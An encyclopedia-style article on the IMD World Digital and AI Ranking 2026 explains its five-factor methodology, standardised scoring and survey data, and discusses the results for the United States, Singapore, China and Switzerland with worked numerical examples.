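# The IMD World Digital and AI Ranking 2026

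## What the ranking measures and how its scores are calculated

The IMD World Digital and AI Ranking 2026 ranks 70 economies by their readiness to adopt and use digital technology and artificial intelligence. The International Institute for Management Development (IMD), a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, released it on 11 November 2026, with the United States first, Singapore second and the Netherlands third. Some sources shorten the name to WDAIR. An "economy" here is a country or territory that IMD ranks separately, so Hong Kong and China each have their own place.

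An economy's readiness is different from the power of the AI systems its companies build. IMD's *The detailed methodology behind the ranking* (2026) assumes that digital transformation takes place mainly in enterprises, private or state-owned, but also in government and society. According to IMD, an economy must combine several capabilities to rank high, put its technical strength to productive use and build enough trust to sustain adoption. An economy could therefore host a leading AI laboratory and still score poorly if its firms, schools and public offices made little use of the technology. RYT9's *TMA เปิดผล "WDAIR 2026" เผยไทยอยู่อันดับ 43 จาก 70 เขตเศรษฐกิจ* (2026), a release from the Thailand Management Association, includes a similar comment from Arturo Bris, who directs the IMD centre behind the ranking. He thinks the countries best placed to benefit from AI are not necessarily those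 with the grandest national rhetoric about it.

### IMD and the earlier digital ranking

That centre is the IMD World Competitiveness Center, whose main publication is the World Competitiveness Ranking, a yearly comparison of whole economies. IMD says this work goes back 38 years and draws on outside statistics and the Center's own survey of senior executives. The digital ranking grew out of the main ranking and uses the same two kinds of data and much the same calculations.

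The IMD World Digital and AI Ranking began in 2017 as the World Digital Competitiveness Ranking (WDCR). IMD introduced it to measure a country's ability to adopt and explore digital technologies that change government, business and society. The first edition had 50 indicators, such as internet speed and the number of patents. IMD grouped them into nine sub-factors, and the sub-factors into three factors: knowledge (the know-how behind new technologies), technology (the conditions in which they develop) and future readiness (how well prepared a society is to exploit them).

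The ranking still had three factors and nine sub-factors in 2025, but the number of indicators had grown from 54 in IMD's *Methodology in a Nutshell* (2023) to 61 in IMD's *The detailed methodology behind the ranking* (2025). Before the redesign, the 2025 edition had already added AI-related patents and yearly private investment in AI, according to IMD's *WCC Digital Report*.

| | Earlier digital ranking, 2025 | 2026 ranking |
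|---|---|---|
| Economies | 69 | 70 |
| Factors | 3 | 5 |
| Sub-factors | 9 | 15 |
| Weight of each sub-factor | about 11.1% | about 6.67% |
| Indicators | 61 | 88 |
| Weight of statistics | two thirds | two thirds |
| Weight of executive survey | one third | one third |

The ranking also shares a smaller proportion of its indicators with the World Competitiveness Ranking, which covers competitiveness in general. In 2025, it shared 36 of its 61 indicators, and only 25 were specific to the digital ranking. In 2026, according to IMD, most of the 88 indicators are specific to the digital and AI ranking.

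A change this large limits comparison with the rankings IMD published in 2025, so IMD recalculated the results for 2022 to 2025 under the 2026 method. A country's place for 2025 can therefore differ between the published and recalculated tables. Switzerland, which is ninth in 2026, is an example. Inside IT's *Schweiz fällt zurück bei Digitalisierung* (2026) gives its published 2025 place, first, while Netzwoche's *Schweiz verliert im KI-Ranking an Boden* (2026) gives the recalculated one, third.

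### Five factors and 15 sub-factors

The five factors of the 2026 ranking are governance, technology and infrastructure, efficiency, workforce development, and values. Each has three sub-factors. *한국 디지털·AI 경쟁력 세계 10위…효율성 10계단 뛰었다* (박, 2026), published by ZDNet Korea, lists all 15 with South Korea's results. *韓 디지털·AI 경쟁력, 70개국 중 10위…인구 2천만 이상 국가 중엔 4위* (박, 2026), published in the newspaper Herald Business, marks which of a sample of indicators are new. The following outline draws on these two articles and the Thai release.

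| Factor | Sub-factors | Sample indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Regulatory framework; digital and AI governance; public leadership | Core government systems index (new); AI policies passed into law; public–private partnerships that support technological development |
| Technology and infrastructure | Technological framework; capital and AI investment; research infrastructure | Research and development (R&D) spending as a share of GDP; AI papers; ease of obtaining venture capital; investment in telecommunications |
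| Efficiency | Practices; business agility; AI adoption | AI adoption index (new); implementation of the national AI strategy (new); agility of companies |
| Workforce development | Talent; education and training; AI readiness | AI readiness index (new); AI education index (new); attraction of highly skilled people from abroad |
| Values | Cybersecurity and AI ethics; trust; social attitudes | Citizens' trust in AI (new); companies' understanding of AI security risks (new); flexibility and adaptability in the face of new challenges |

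Five of the 15 sub-factors, one in each factor, have AI in their names. All sub-factors have equal weight, so these five account for a third of the total. That share is only a rough gauge of how much AI affects the result, because Capital and AI investment covers investment in general as well as investment in AI, and some indicators about AI fall under other sub-factors. Much of the ranking still assesses whether an economy has the schools, laws, networks and companies that any digital technology needs.

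The ranking as a whole is meant to measure readiness, but "AI readiness" is also the name of one sub-factor within workforce development, and an "AI readiness index" is one indicator. South Korea, for example, ranks eighth on the AI readiness index, fifteenth in the AI readiness sub-factor and tenth overall.

Several of the new indicators are themselves indices. Besides the four in the table, the Thai release mentions the Network Readiness Index, a new indicator in the efficiency factor on which Thailand ranks 61st. An index combines several measures into one figure, so when IMD uses one as one of its 88 indicators, it also adopts the compiler's decisions about what to include and how much each part should count. A single figure can cover matters for which comparable raw data on 70 economies would be hard to find, but a reader who wants to know why an economy scored badly on the indicator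 has to look up a second methodology. The ranking could also count something twice, such as internet speed, if the borrowed index includes it and the ranking measures it elsewhere.

### The ten highest places

| Rank | Economy |
|---|---|
| 1 | United States |
| 2 | Singapore |
| 3 | Netherlands |
| 4 | Denmark |
| 5 | Canada |
| 6 | Sweden |
| 7 | China |
| 8 | Finland |
| 9 | Switzerland |
| 10 | South Korea |

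IMD ranks the economies by their index score, the final result of its calculation. Switzerland's score is 93.55. Hong Kong ranks 11th, Taiwan 13th, the United Arab Emirates 15th and Japan 19th.

Small economies do well in the ranking. Of the 70 economies ranked, 32 have at least 20 million inhabitants, but only four of these are in the top ten: the United States, Canada, China and South Korea, in that order. Small economies do well partly because some indicators adjust for size. For example, IMD divides R&D spending by GDP. It also provides population, GDP and the exchange rate only as background data and leaves them out of the calculation. A big economy therefore gets no credit for size itself, although an indicator that counted totals, such as the number of papers published, would favour it.

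### Where the data come from

IMD distinguishes "hard" from "soft" data. Hard data, or statistical indicators, are published figures, such as the speed of internet connections. Soft data, or survey indicators, come from executives' answers about the economy where they work, such as how agile its companies are.

IMD gets its statistics from international, national and regional organisations, private institutions, and its partner institutes in the ranked economies. For the two AI indicators added in 2025, for example, the patent figures came from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, and the private investment figures came from the data company Quid through Stanford University's annual AI Index.

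IMD's *A reputable ranking needs a solid methodology* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of the survey. It describes the World Competitiveness Ranking, but IMD applies the same method to its digital ranking "with certain nuances". The Center ran the survey online between February and April 2026, and 6,900 executives took part. They answered each question on a scale from 1 (most negative) to 6 (most positive). IMD averaged the answers for each economy and converted the average to a scale from 0 to 10.

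Partner institutes help distribute the questionnaires. The Center worked with 73 of them in 60 countries at the time of the last edition of the earlier digital ranking (IMD, 2025). Many are business associations, such as the Confederation of Danish Industry and the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The partner in China is an institute at Tsinghua University, in Hong Kong it is the Trade Development Council, and in Bahrain and Jordan it is a government ministry. IMD describes the respondents online as executives but gives no quotas there by industry or company size. It refers readers to its booklet and yearbook for a fuller explanation.

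The respondents are managers whom IMD reaches partly through business networks. They are well placed to judge how quickly companies adapt, but they judge schools and public services partly as outsiders. Executives in one economy may also give more generous scores than those in another.

Chance also affects the survey scores. Spread evenly, 6,900 respondents would make about 99 per economy. If individual answers to a question typically lie 1.2 points from their average on the six-point scale, the average of 99 answers has a standard error of about 0.12 points, or 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 10. Two economies would then have to differ by roughly two thirds of a point on the 0–10 scale before chance became an unlikely explanation. The spread of 1.2 is an assumption, and the real samples surely vary in size, but the rough size of the error suggests that neighbouring ranks on a single survey indicator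 often mean little. Such errors partly cancel out over many questions.

### Standardised values

Internet speed, patents and executives' opinions come in different units, so IMD cannot simply add them up. It first converts each into a standardised value, which expresses how far an economy lies from the average of all 70:

**standardised value = (the economy's figure − the average of the 70 economies) ÷ the standard deviation**

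The standard deviation measures how widely the 70 figures spread around their average. A standardised value of 0 means the economy is exactly average on the indicator, +1 means it is one standard deviation above average, and −1 means it is one below. For indicators where a lower figure is better, the sign of the standardised value must be reversed before the values are added together.

This formula gives the same standardised values whatever unit is used, for example whether R&D spending is measured in dollars or francs. For the same reason, IMD's conversion of survey answers from the 1–6 scale to the 0–10 scale changes only how the answers are presented, provided it stretches the scale evenly.

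All the values are relative. The 70 standardised values on each indicator sum to zero, so when one economy's value rises, the combined value of the others falls by the same amount. An economy whose internet connections become faster can still receive a lower value if the average speed rises by more.

One extreme figure can also push the other economies' scores closer together. Imagine that 69 economies had identical private investment in AI and one had far more. The formula would give the outlier a value of about 8.3 and each of the rest about −0.12, whether the outlier had twice as much or a thousand times as much. Real data are never this extreme, but when an indicator uses raw totals and a few economies hold most of the total, those few score far above the others, whose scores differ little.

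### Weights and aggregation

IMD then combines the standardised values, giving each of the 15 sub-factors the same weight, about 6.67%. Each factor contains three sub-factors and so counts for 20%, compared with a third in the earlier digital ranking, which had three factors. Statistical indicators together count for two thirds of the overall ranking and survey indicators for one third.

IMD states the two-thirds rule for the ranking as a whole but not the split within each sub-factor. In 2025, 40 of the 61 indicators (66%) were statistical, so the overall split closely matched the indicator counts. The World Competitiveness Ranking of 2026 has almost the same proportion, with 172 statistical indicators and 92 from the survey. A sub-factor about attitudes probably relies more on executives' opinions than one about research infrastructure does. Two economies with equal overall scores may therefore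 depend on the survey in different parts of their results.

IMD adds up an economy's distances from the average, not its ranks. South Korea's results in technology and infrastructure illustrate this. 박 of ZDNet Korea lists the country as third in research infrastructure, 11th in technological framework and 22nd in capital and AI investment. Those ranks average 12, yet South Korea comes third in the overall factor. This is partly because few economies do well in all three sub-factors, so one that does rises in the overall factor. A rank of third also doesn't show how far an economy is above the average. South Korea has the world's highest R&D spending relative to GDP, and if its distance from the average is large, all of that distance counts toward the total.

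### A worked example

Suppose a ranking covers three economies, Norland, Estmar and Suvia, and uses two indicators. The statistical indicator is R&D spending as a share of GDP. The survey indicator is executives' average rating of how agile companies are. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out sub-factors and applies the weights of two thirds and one third directly.

| | Norland | Estmar | Suvia |
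|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending, % of GDP | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Standardised value | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Agility of companies, scale 1–6 | 3.85 | 4.40 | 3.75 |
| Agility of companies, scale 0–10 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Standardised value | −0.43 | 1.14 | −0.71 |
| Weighted total | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.90 |

Average R&D spending is 3.0% of GDP and the standard deviation is 1.0, so Norland gets (4.0 − 3.0) ÷ 1.0 = 1.00. For the survey, the conversion subtracts 1 from each rating and doubles the rest, which turns Norland's 3.85 into 5.7. The average on the longer scale is 6.0 and the standard deviation 0.7, so Norland gets (5.7 − 6.0) ÷ 0.7 = −0.43. Its total is ⅔ × 1.00 + ⅓ × (−0.43) = 0.52. (The standard deviations here use the version of the formula that divides by the number of economies minus one. Dividing by the full number would enlarge every value by the same proportion and leave the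 order alone.)

Norland scores higher than Estmar because IMD gives statistics twice the weight of survey answers. With equal weights, Estmar would lead by 0.57 to 0.29. Giving statistics more weight is defensible because they do not depend on anyone's mood or standards, but someone who thinks managers know more about agility than statistics can capture might reasonably give the survey more weight than IMD does.

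If Suvia's R&D spending falls from 2.0% to 1.0% of GDP and every other figure stays the same, the average drops to 2.67 and the standard deviation grows to 1.53. The larger standard deviation makes Norland's lead of one percentage point over Estmar worth less in standardised terms. Norland's total becomes 0.44 and Estmar's 0.53, so Estmar overtakes Norland even though neither country's own figures have changed.

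With 70 economies, any single one affects the average and the spread much less than Suvia does here, but it still has some effect, which matters most when two totals are close. In the release on RYT9, the Thailand Management Association lists the addition of a new economy as one reason why scores and ranks in 2026 differ from those published a year earlier.

The last step converts the totals into index scores. IMD's method page ends with the aggregation of the sub-factors and gives no formula for this conversion. One possible convention sets the highest total to 100 and the lowest to 0, which gives Norland 100, Estmar 90 and Suvia 0. Another sets the highest to 100 and deducts ten points per unit of distance from the leader, which gives Estmar 98.6 and Suvia 85.7. Both preserve the order and the relative size of the gaps, but Estmar trails Norland by 10 points under the first and by 1.4 under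 the second. Switzerland's score of 93.55 also depends on the scale IMD chose. It does not mean that Switzerland is 93.55% ready for AI, and a gap of one point has no meaning outside the ranking.

### Why an indicator in a small sub-factor counts for more

The 88 indicators are spread unevenly over the 15 sub-factors. In its account of the World Competitiveness Ranking, IMD explains that some subjects take more indicators to assess than others, as education does compared with prices. Equal weights for the sub-factors keep a subject from dominating merely because plenty of data exist on it.

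Individual indicators therefore have unequal weights. Each sub-factor makes up 6.67% of the total. If indicators within a sub-factor count equally, each one carries 2.22% (6.67 ÷ 3) in a sub-factor with three indicators and 0.67% (6.67 ÷ 10) in a sub-factor with ten. If all 88 indicators counted the same, each would carry 1.14%.

An economy that is one standard deviation above average on a single indicator in the small sub-factor, and average on everything else, has a total of 0.022. An economy that is equally far above average on three indicators in the large sub-factor, and average on everything else, has a slightly lower total of 0.020. An outdated statistic or an unrepresentative set of survey answers also distorts the total over three times as much in the small sub-factor as in the large one.

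Sub-factors with few indicators can also affect the final order more than those with many, even though each has a nominal weight of 6.67%. When indicators are largely unrelated, an economy's good and bad results tend to cancel out, and the more indicators there are, the more they cancel. The average of three unrelated standardised values has a standard deviation of about 0.58 across economies, compared with about 0.32 for the average of ten, so the smaller sub-factor would spread economies further apart. Indicators within a sub-factor are usually somewhat related, which weakens the effect, and IMD could remove it by standardising the sub-factor results again before adding them up.

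A change in rank on a single indicator does not show how much that indicator affected a country's overall result. South Korea, for example, rose 26 places on the agility of companies, from 46th to 20th. The effect on its overall result depends on how far its standardised value moved and on how many other indicators share the same sub-factor.

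## The United States, Singapore and China: three ways to a high place

The United States, Singapore and China came first, second and seventh in the 2026 ranking, and IMD gives a different reason for each result.

| Economy | Rank | Places on the five factors | IMD's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | Outside the top five on at least one | Investment, a strong technology sector, research, light regulation |
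| Singapore | 2 | Top five on all five | Balance across all factors |
| China | 7 | Outside the top five on at least one | Deployment and expansion led by the state |

The Thailand Management Association's release describes Singapore as the only economy in the top five on every factor. The United States ranks first overall, but must therefore be sixth or lower on at least one factor.

### The United States

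According to Montañez Romero's *EU y China, las dos economías mejor preparadas para la IA* (2026), IMD attributes the American lead to high investment, a powerful technology sector, strong research and commercialisation, and relatively light regulation. ПРАЙМ's *IMD назвала США, Сингапур и Нидерланды самыми развитыми странами в сфере ИИ* (2026) quotes a shorter list of reasons from the IMD report: the technological ecosystem, commercial potential and mild regulation.

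The technology and infrastructure factor has one sub-factor for investment and another for research, so both affect the scores directly. South Korea has the highest R&D spending relative to GDP, so the American advantage in research probably shows more in measures of volume, or in how readily companies turn research into products. The ranking also has an indicator for the market capitalisation of IT and media companies, on which Switzerland does very badly, according to Inside IT. The United States should do very well on it because Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft are based there, even if IMD adjusts the figure for the size of the economy.

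The Network Readiness Index, which IMD now uses as an indicator in the efficiency factor, is probably another strength for the United States and Singapore. They ranked first and third in the index's 2025 edition, according to Portulans Institute's *United States, Finland, and Singapore retain top three spots*.

It is less clear how light regulation would raise the score. The governance factor includes indicators for the regulatory framework for AI and for AI policies passed into law, and both seem to reward economies for having rules. Netzwoche reports Switzerland's low ranks on them as a shortfall. If so, an economy with few AI rules would lose points on governance. Light regulation could still help indirectly, by speeding up adoption, attracting investment or leading executives to rate the business environment more highly in surveys. The scores alone do not show whether any of this happened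 in the United States, so this part of IMD's explanation is an interpretation.

### Singapore

Singapore is consistently strong but does not lead every sub-factor. According to Xinhua's *Hong Kong ranks 4th in Asia in digital, AI competitiveness* (2026), Hong Kong ranks first in technological framework, practices, and education and training. Switzerland ranks first in regulatory framework, so Singapore is second or lower in at least four of the 15 sub-factors. It must rank first, second or fourth on efficiency, because South Korea is third and Hong Kong fifth.

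A balanced result matters if the factors depend on one another. For example, a hospital that wants to use AI to read X-rays needs a reliable network, staff who understand the software, rules on patient data, and patients who accept the practice. If one of these is missing, the others are of little use. The Thailand Management Association similarly says in its release that in many organisations the technology is ready before the structures that should support it, and that AI produces large economic effects only when its surroundings are ready too.

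Singapore may find balance easier than most economies because it is a city-state, with one main level of government and no remote regions to connect. But being compact isn't enough, since Hong Kong is also a single city and ranks only tenth on technology and infrastructure.

### China

China ranks seventh overall and second in Asia, behind Singapore and ahead of South Korea and Hong Kong. According to the Thai release, China emphasises deployment and expansion by the state.

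Several parts of the ranking can reward this approach. Governance includes a sub-factor for public leadership, efficiency includes an indicator for the implementation of the national AI strategy, and Netzwoche mentions another for the use of AI in cities. A government that tells its ministries and cities to adopt AI can improve on such measures fairly quickly. However, these measures are better evidence that a programme exists than that it works. For example, a city can install AI traffic control without shortening journeys. The executive survey could correct for this, but it is a weak check where managers have reason to avoid criticising the government.

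China ranks seventh, although the headline of Montañez Romero's article names the United States ("EU", short for *Estados Unidos*) and China as the two best-prepared economies. The article's text, from the Spanish news agency EFE, gives China's rank correctly. ABC Color ran the EFE report under a correct headline, *Estados Unidos y Singapur, las dos economías mejor preparadas para la IA* (2026).

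### How strength on one factor offsets weakness on another

IMD averages the five equally weighted factors, so an economy can lead the ranking with an uneven profile. An economy that loses one standard deviation on governance can offset it by gaining one standard deviation on technology and infrastructure, or a quarter of a standard deviation on each of the other four factors.

Suppose that two economies have the following results on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

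| | Uneven economy | Even economy |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 60 | 87 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 100 | 87 |
| Efficiency | 100 | 87 |
| Workforce development | 96 | 87 |
| Values | 84 | 87 |
| Ordinary average | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| Geometric mean | 86.5 | 87.0 |

The uneven economy wins on the ordinary average, although its governance is 27 points worse. The geometric mean reverses the order. It multiplies the five figures and takes the fifth root, so a low figure drags down the result by more than an equally large surplus elsewhere can lift it. (It only works with positive numbers, so IMD would have to convert its standardised values to another scale first.)

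The choice between these averages depends on whether strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. An ordinary average assumes that it can, with more investment replacing missing trust at a fixed rate. IMD's account of AI suggests that the factors are partly complements, as in the hospital example, where good software cannot replace the patients' consent. If so, the ordinary average scores uneven economies too highly, and Singapore deserves more credit for its balance than the ranking gives it. Whether that would put Singapore first depends on the size of the American lead and how weak the weakest American factor is.

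South Korea is the clearest case in the top ten of strong factors offsetting a weaker one. It is third on technology and infrastructure, third on efficiency and 27th on governance, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Climbs to 10th in 2026 IMD World Digital and AI* (2026). Since 27th out of 70 is still in the upper half, governance probably adds a little to South Korea's total, but much less than the other two factors.

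### The claimed tension between technology and governance

According to the Thai release, IMD's results show that the economies with the strongest technology tend to rank lower on governance. ICTjournal's *Compétitivité numérique et IA* (2026) states in a subheading that the United States and China dominate technology, while Europe dominates governance.

South Korea fits the claim, but Singapore contradicts it because it ranks in the top five on both factors. Thailand, 43rd overall, also ranks higher on technology and infrastructure (23rd) than on governance (55th), but it trails Singapore and South Korea on both. In the Network Readiness Index, the United States ranks first on technology and ninth on governance, which is consistent with the claim, though ninth is not a weak result.

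A technology leader would typically rank lower on governance than on technology even if the two were not in tension. An economy near the top on one measure has little room to rank higher on another and a lot of room to rank lower. For example, the two factors might have a correlation of 0.7 across the 70 economies, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means one exactly predicts the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, an economy that ranks third on technology is about 1.8 standard deviations above average. Its expected governance score is then 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26 standard deviations above average, which is roughly eighth place. Leaders on governance would likewise typically rank lower on technology.

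South Korea ranks 27th on governance, well below eighth. But if we assume a correlation of 0.7 between technology and governance, about one in eleven economies with technology as good as South Korea's would rank that low or lower, so a single case proves little. A weaker correlation would make South Korea's result even less unusual.

Looking only at the top ten makes the tension seem stronger than it is. Suppose an economy needs to average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean across the five factors to reach tenth place. If it scores 0.3 on governance, it needs an average of about 1.18 on the other four, but if it scores 1.4, it needs only 0.9. Among economies near the threshold, those with weaker governance therefore tend to be stronger elsewhere, because economies that are weak on both do not make the list. A fair test would use all 70 economies. The two factors probably rise together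 across that full group, because rich economies can usually afford both good networks and competent regulators.

Strong technology and strong governance could still conflict among economies at a similar level of wealth. A government that depends on a large technology industry may hesitate to regulate it, and strict rules may drive some investment elsewhere. Singapore's results show that an economy can combine the two, but not that a large country could easily do the same.

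The Thai release says Europe builds readiness through consumer protection, governance and safety. Five European countries are in the top ten, even though Europe has few large AI developers. According to Netzwoche, however, IMD finds that many European countries are slow to turn strong governance into practice. They lag in adoption, which IMD measures mostly under efficiency. An economy can have excellent networks and laboratories and still be slow to use AI. European results vary widely, from third place for the Netherlands to 18th for Germany, 21st for France and 35th for Italy.

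### Light regulation as an aid or a deferred cost

IMD's comments support two readings of light regulation. The first is that it helps companies adopt AI. A bank can start using AI to assess loan applications sooner if it needs no approval, and it can drop the system cheaply if the results are poor. When many companies run such trials, they learn early where AI is useful, even though most of the trials fail. This reading fits IMD's explanation of the American lead.

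In the second reading, light regulation postpones costs. The Thai release warns that weak governance may lead to costs later and that the real commercial opportunities belong to countries and organisations that use AI in ways the public accepts. If the bank's system turns out to reject good applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the bank may have to compensate them and rebuild the system, and legislators may pass stricter rules than they would have at the start. The rejected applicants also bear part of the loss, so the bank has too little reason to prevent the problem.

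According to the release, who gains from AI depends on whether experiments become cheaper, whether they are safe, whether the technology is easy to integrate, and whether society trusts it. Light regulation clearly helps make experiments cheaper, but the two readings differ on how it affects safety and trust.

In the executive survey, 50.4% of respondents worldwide named a shortage of technical specialists as an obstacle to using AI on a large scale, more than named any other obstacle, ICTjournal reports. An average of 47.6% named cybersecurity risks and data leaks, which good rules on data security could reduce. Since regulation was not the most common complaint, better training would probably increase adoption more than lighter rules would in most places. The worldwide figures may hide large differences, though, because executives in lightly regulated economies have little regulation to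 complain about.

Comparisons between economies are also inconclusive, though they show that good governance neither prevents fast adoption nor guarantees it. Singapore is in the top five on both governance and efficiency, South Korea is third on efficiency with middling governance, and many European economies have strong governance but slow adoption.

If weak governance does harm only after a delay, a single year's results cannot show it. The recalculated results for 2022 to 2025 allow a rough test of whether economies with weak governance in 2022 had lost ground on trust or adoption by 2026, compared with economies that started with similar technology. Four years may be too short for the harm to appear, especially with AI systems that companies introduced only recently.

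### AI use and public trust

IMD also finds that AI use is growing faster than public trust in the United States (ranked first), Canada (fifth), Germany (18th) and France (21st), so the gap is not limited to the highest-ranked economies.

The ranking's most direct measure of AI use is the AI adoption index, in the efficiency factor, and its most direct measure of trust is the indicator for citizens' trust in AI, in the values factor. ICTjournal mentions two related indicators, for whether companies act to limit bias in AI algorithms and for how far an economy addresses worries about losing jobs to AI, but these concern reasons for trusting AI more than trust itself.

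A claim about growth needs figures from at least two years, and ranks are a poor substitute because they also depend on other countries' results. Whether AI use has grown faster than trust can also depend on the units. For example, if the share of people who use AI grows from 40% to 50% and average trust rises from 5.0 to 5.2 on a ten-point scale, use has grown by 25% and trust by 4%. But if the standard deviation across countries is 15 percentage points for use and 0.3 points for trust, both have risen by two thirds of a standard deviation. A claim that use has grown faster is therefore clear only when trust is flat or falling, or when the same people have answered comparable questions about both.

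Even a real gap between use and trust is not necessarily a bad sign. People may use AI for tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as drafting an email, and sensibly distrust it for medical advice. It is more worrying if employers or public offices impose AI on people who do not want it, because that adoption may not last. An indicator that counts users does not distinguish between these cases.

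A loss of trust has a fairly small effect on an economy's score in the ranking. Trust is one of 15 sub-factors, so a fall of one standard deviation in the whole sub-factor lowers the total by about 0.067. An equal rise in AI adoption would offset that fall.

### IMD's ranking of companies

IMD also ranks companies by AI maturity, meaning how far they have developed their use of AI. Montañez Romero reports that the ranking began in 2024 and that Nvidia came first in the latest edition, for the second year in a row.

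| Rank | Company | Home economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia | United States |
| 2 | Alphabet | United States |
| 3 | Microsoft | United States |
| 4 | SoftBank | Japan |
| 5 | Samsung | South Korea |
| 6 | Amazon | United States |
| 7 | Tencent | China |
| 8 | Alibaba | China |
| 9 | Qualcomm | United States |
| 10 | Meta | United States |

ПРАЙМ counts 11 American and three Chinese companies in the top 20. Half of the top 20 are in software and IT services, and five make chips or devices. Only two, the German industrial group Siemens and the American bank JPMorgan Chase, are outside the technology sector. The list is therefore little help in judging the ordinary companies whose adoption of AI matters most to the country ranking.

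Asian companies hold 22 of the top 50 places, more than twice as many as in 2025. IMD attributes this partly to their AI patents. According to IMD's analysis, reported in Gestión's *Estados Unidos lidera el ranking de economías mejor preparadas para la IA* (2026), China holds 18% of AI patents, and Japan and South Korea together hold 29%. These shares are only a loose guide to who has the better technology, because patent counts weight minor improvements and important inventions equally.

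IMD's company ranking, the *AI Maturity Ranking 2026* (2025, updated in 2026), does not appear to be used in the country scores. IMD says it combines outside statistics and its executive survey to produce those scores. The company ranking belongs to IMD's work on digital and AI transformation, while a different part of the school, the World Competitiveness Center, produces the country ranking.

Company and economy rankings can still move together, because a successful company improves some of its home economy's statistics. Nvidia's market value, for example, counts toward the American figure for the capitalisation of IT and media companies. But the link is loose. Japan has the fourth-ranked company and ranks 19th among economies, while Singapore, the Netherlands and Denmark rank second, third and fourth without a company in the top ten.

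## Switzerland: from first place to ninth under a new method

Switzerland fell to ninth place, down eight places from its published 2025 rank, or six from its recalculated one. In the published 2025 ranking, it came first, ahead of the United States and Singapore (IMD, *Switzerland leads 69 nations in digital competitiveness*, 2025).

| Comparison | Swiss places | Places lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 as published, against 2025 recalculated | 1st to 3rd | 2 |
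| 2025 recalculated, against 2026 | 3rd to 9th | 6 |

The first row compares two methods for the same year, so the change of method explains those two places. The second row compares two years under nominally the same method, so the six-place drop looks like a real decline. This is true only if IMD had the same indicators for both years.

Reports on other economies can be just as ambiguous. For example, Dynamic Business' *Australia climbed the rankings on digital skills and investment* reports that Australia rose from 19th to 16th but does not specify which 2025 table the 19th place comes from.

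Six places may also represent a fairly small difference in score. Switzerland has 93.55 points. If the leader has 100, the top nine economies are within 6.45 points of each other, with an average gap of about 0.8 points between adjacent ranks. At that average, a difference of six places would be about five points.

### How IMD could have recalculated 2025

IMD's method page describes the 2026 edition and does not explain how IMD recalculated earlier years. Netzwoche and ICTjournal advise caution in comparing years but do not explain the recalculation either.

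Several AI indicators are new, and some are hard to extend to earlier years. Patents and investments carry dates, so their statistics are easy to calculate for past years. But if IMD first asked executives a survey question in early 2026, it has no answers from 2025. It could have handled such gaps in several ways, with very different effects on Switzerland's result.

| Treatment of an indicator with no 2025 figure | Effect on the change from 2025 to 2026 |
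|---|---|
| Find an older figure from the same source | The change reflects real movement relative to other economies |
| Leave the indicator out for 2025 | A weak result on the indicator looks like a fall in 2026 |
| Use the 2026 figure for both years | The indicator adds nothing to the change and may hide real movement |

IMD may have combined these treatments. It gives Switzerland a 2025 rank in both the AI governance and AI adoption sub-factors, so it must have had some figures, or substitutes for them, for each.

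According to Inside IT, IMD attributes Switzerland's lower place mainly to new criteria on the use of AI in government and business. These criteria can easily explain why the recalculated 2025 place is lower than the published one. They can explain the other six places of the fall only if IMD left some of the new criteria out of the recalculation. But Inside IT compares the 2026 ranking with the published 2025 one, so IMD's comment may not have been about those six places.

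### Whether missing data could explain the falls

Some of Switzerland's falls in rank are much larger than others. The last column of the next table converts each pair of ranks into standard deviations, assuming the 70 results follow a bell curve. On that assumption, third place is about 1.8 standard deviations above average and 31st place is about 0.2 above.

| | 2025, recalculated | 2026 | Approximate fall in standard deviations |
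|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3rd | 9th | 0.6 |
| Digital and AI governance (sub-factor) | 3rd | 31st | 1.6 |
| AI adoption (sub-factor) | 11th | 28th | 0.8 |
| Efficiency (factor) | 5th | 16th | 0.8 |

The fall in AI governance is unlikely to reflect a real change over one year, because laws, public agencies and government computer systems change slowly. If Switzerland had stood still while others advanced, 28 economies would have had to overtake it within about twelve months.

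Missing data could produce a fall of this size without any change in Switzerland. Suppose the sub-factor has six indicators, close to the average of 5.9, and IMD had 2025 figures for only three of them. Suppose also that any two indicators have a correlation of 0.4. If Switzerland is 1.4 standard deviations above average on each of the three older indicators, it ranks about third in 2025. Its place in 2026 then depends on the three new ones:

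- If it averages −0.2 on them, the value that goes with about 41st place on a single indicator, it drops to about 14th.
- If it averages −1.2, which goes with about 62nd place, it drops to about 32nd.

Middling results on three new indicators would therefore explain less than half of the fall in places. The full fall would require very bad results on at least some of them, or more than three new indicators. If four of the six indicators were new, an average of about −0.6 on those four would be enough, equivalent to about 51st place.

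Inside IT reports that Switzerland is far behind on government systems, and the core government systems index is new in 2026. The weakness is older than the index. *The quality and availability of digital talent*, from the Swiss government's small-business portal kmu.admin.ch, noted that the country lagged in digital public administration even while it ranked first in the world. An old weakness that IMD had not previously measured in this way would look like a sudden decline.

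The same explanation fits AI adoption, because the AI adoption index and the indicator for implementing the national AI strategy are both new. Switzerland ranks 45th on the strategy indicator and 48th for the use of AI in cities. But a real fall relative to other countries is more plausible here than in governance, because companies can adopt AI quickly and Swiss companies may have been slower than others. ICTjournal reports that Swiss executives, in their free-text answers to the survey, complained of too little commitment from top management and boards.

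The fall in AI adoption doesn't fully explain the fall in efficiency, which also includes the sub-factors practices and business agility. If the three sub-factors have equal spreads and pairwise correlations of 0.6, the fall in AI adoption would take Switzerland from fifth to about eighth in efficiency. It came 16th, so it must also have lost ground on practices, business agility or both. New indicators could have caused that too, since the Network Readiness Index is new in this factor. But if executives simply rated Swiss companies as less agile than a year earlier, that part of the fall reflects a real change, at least in their opinion.

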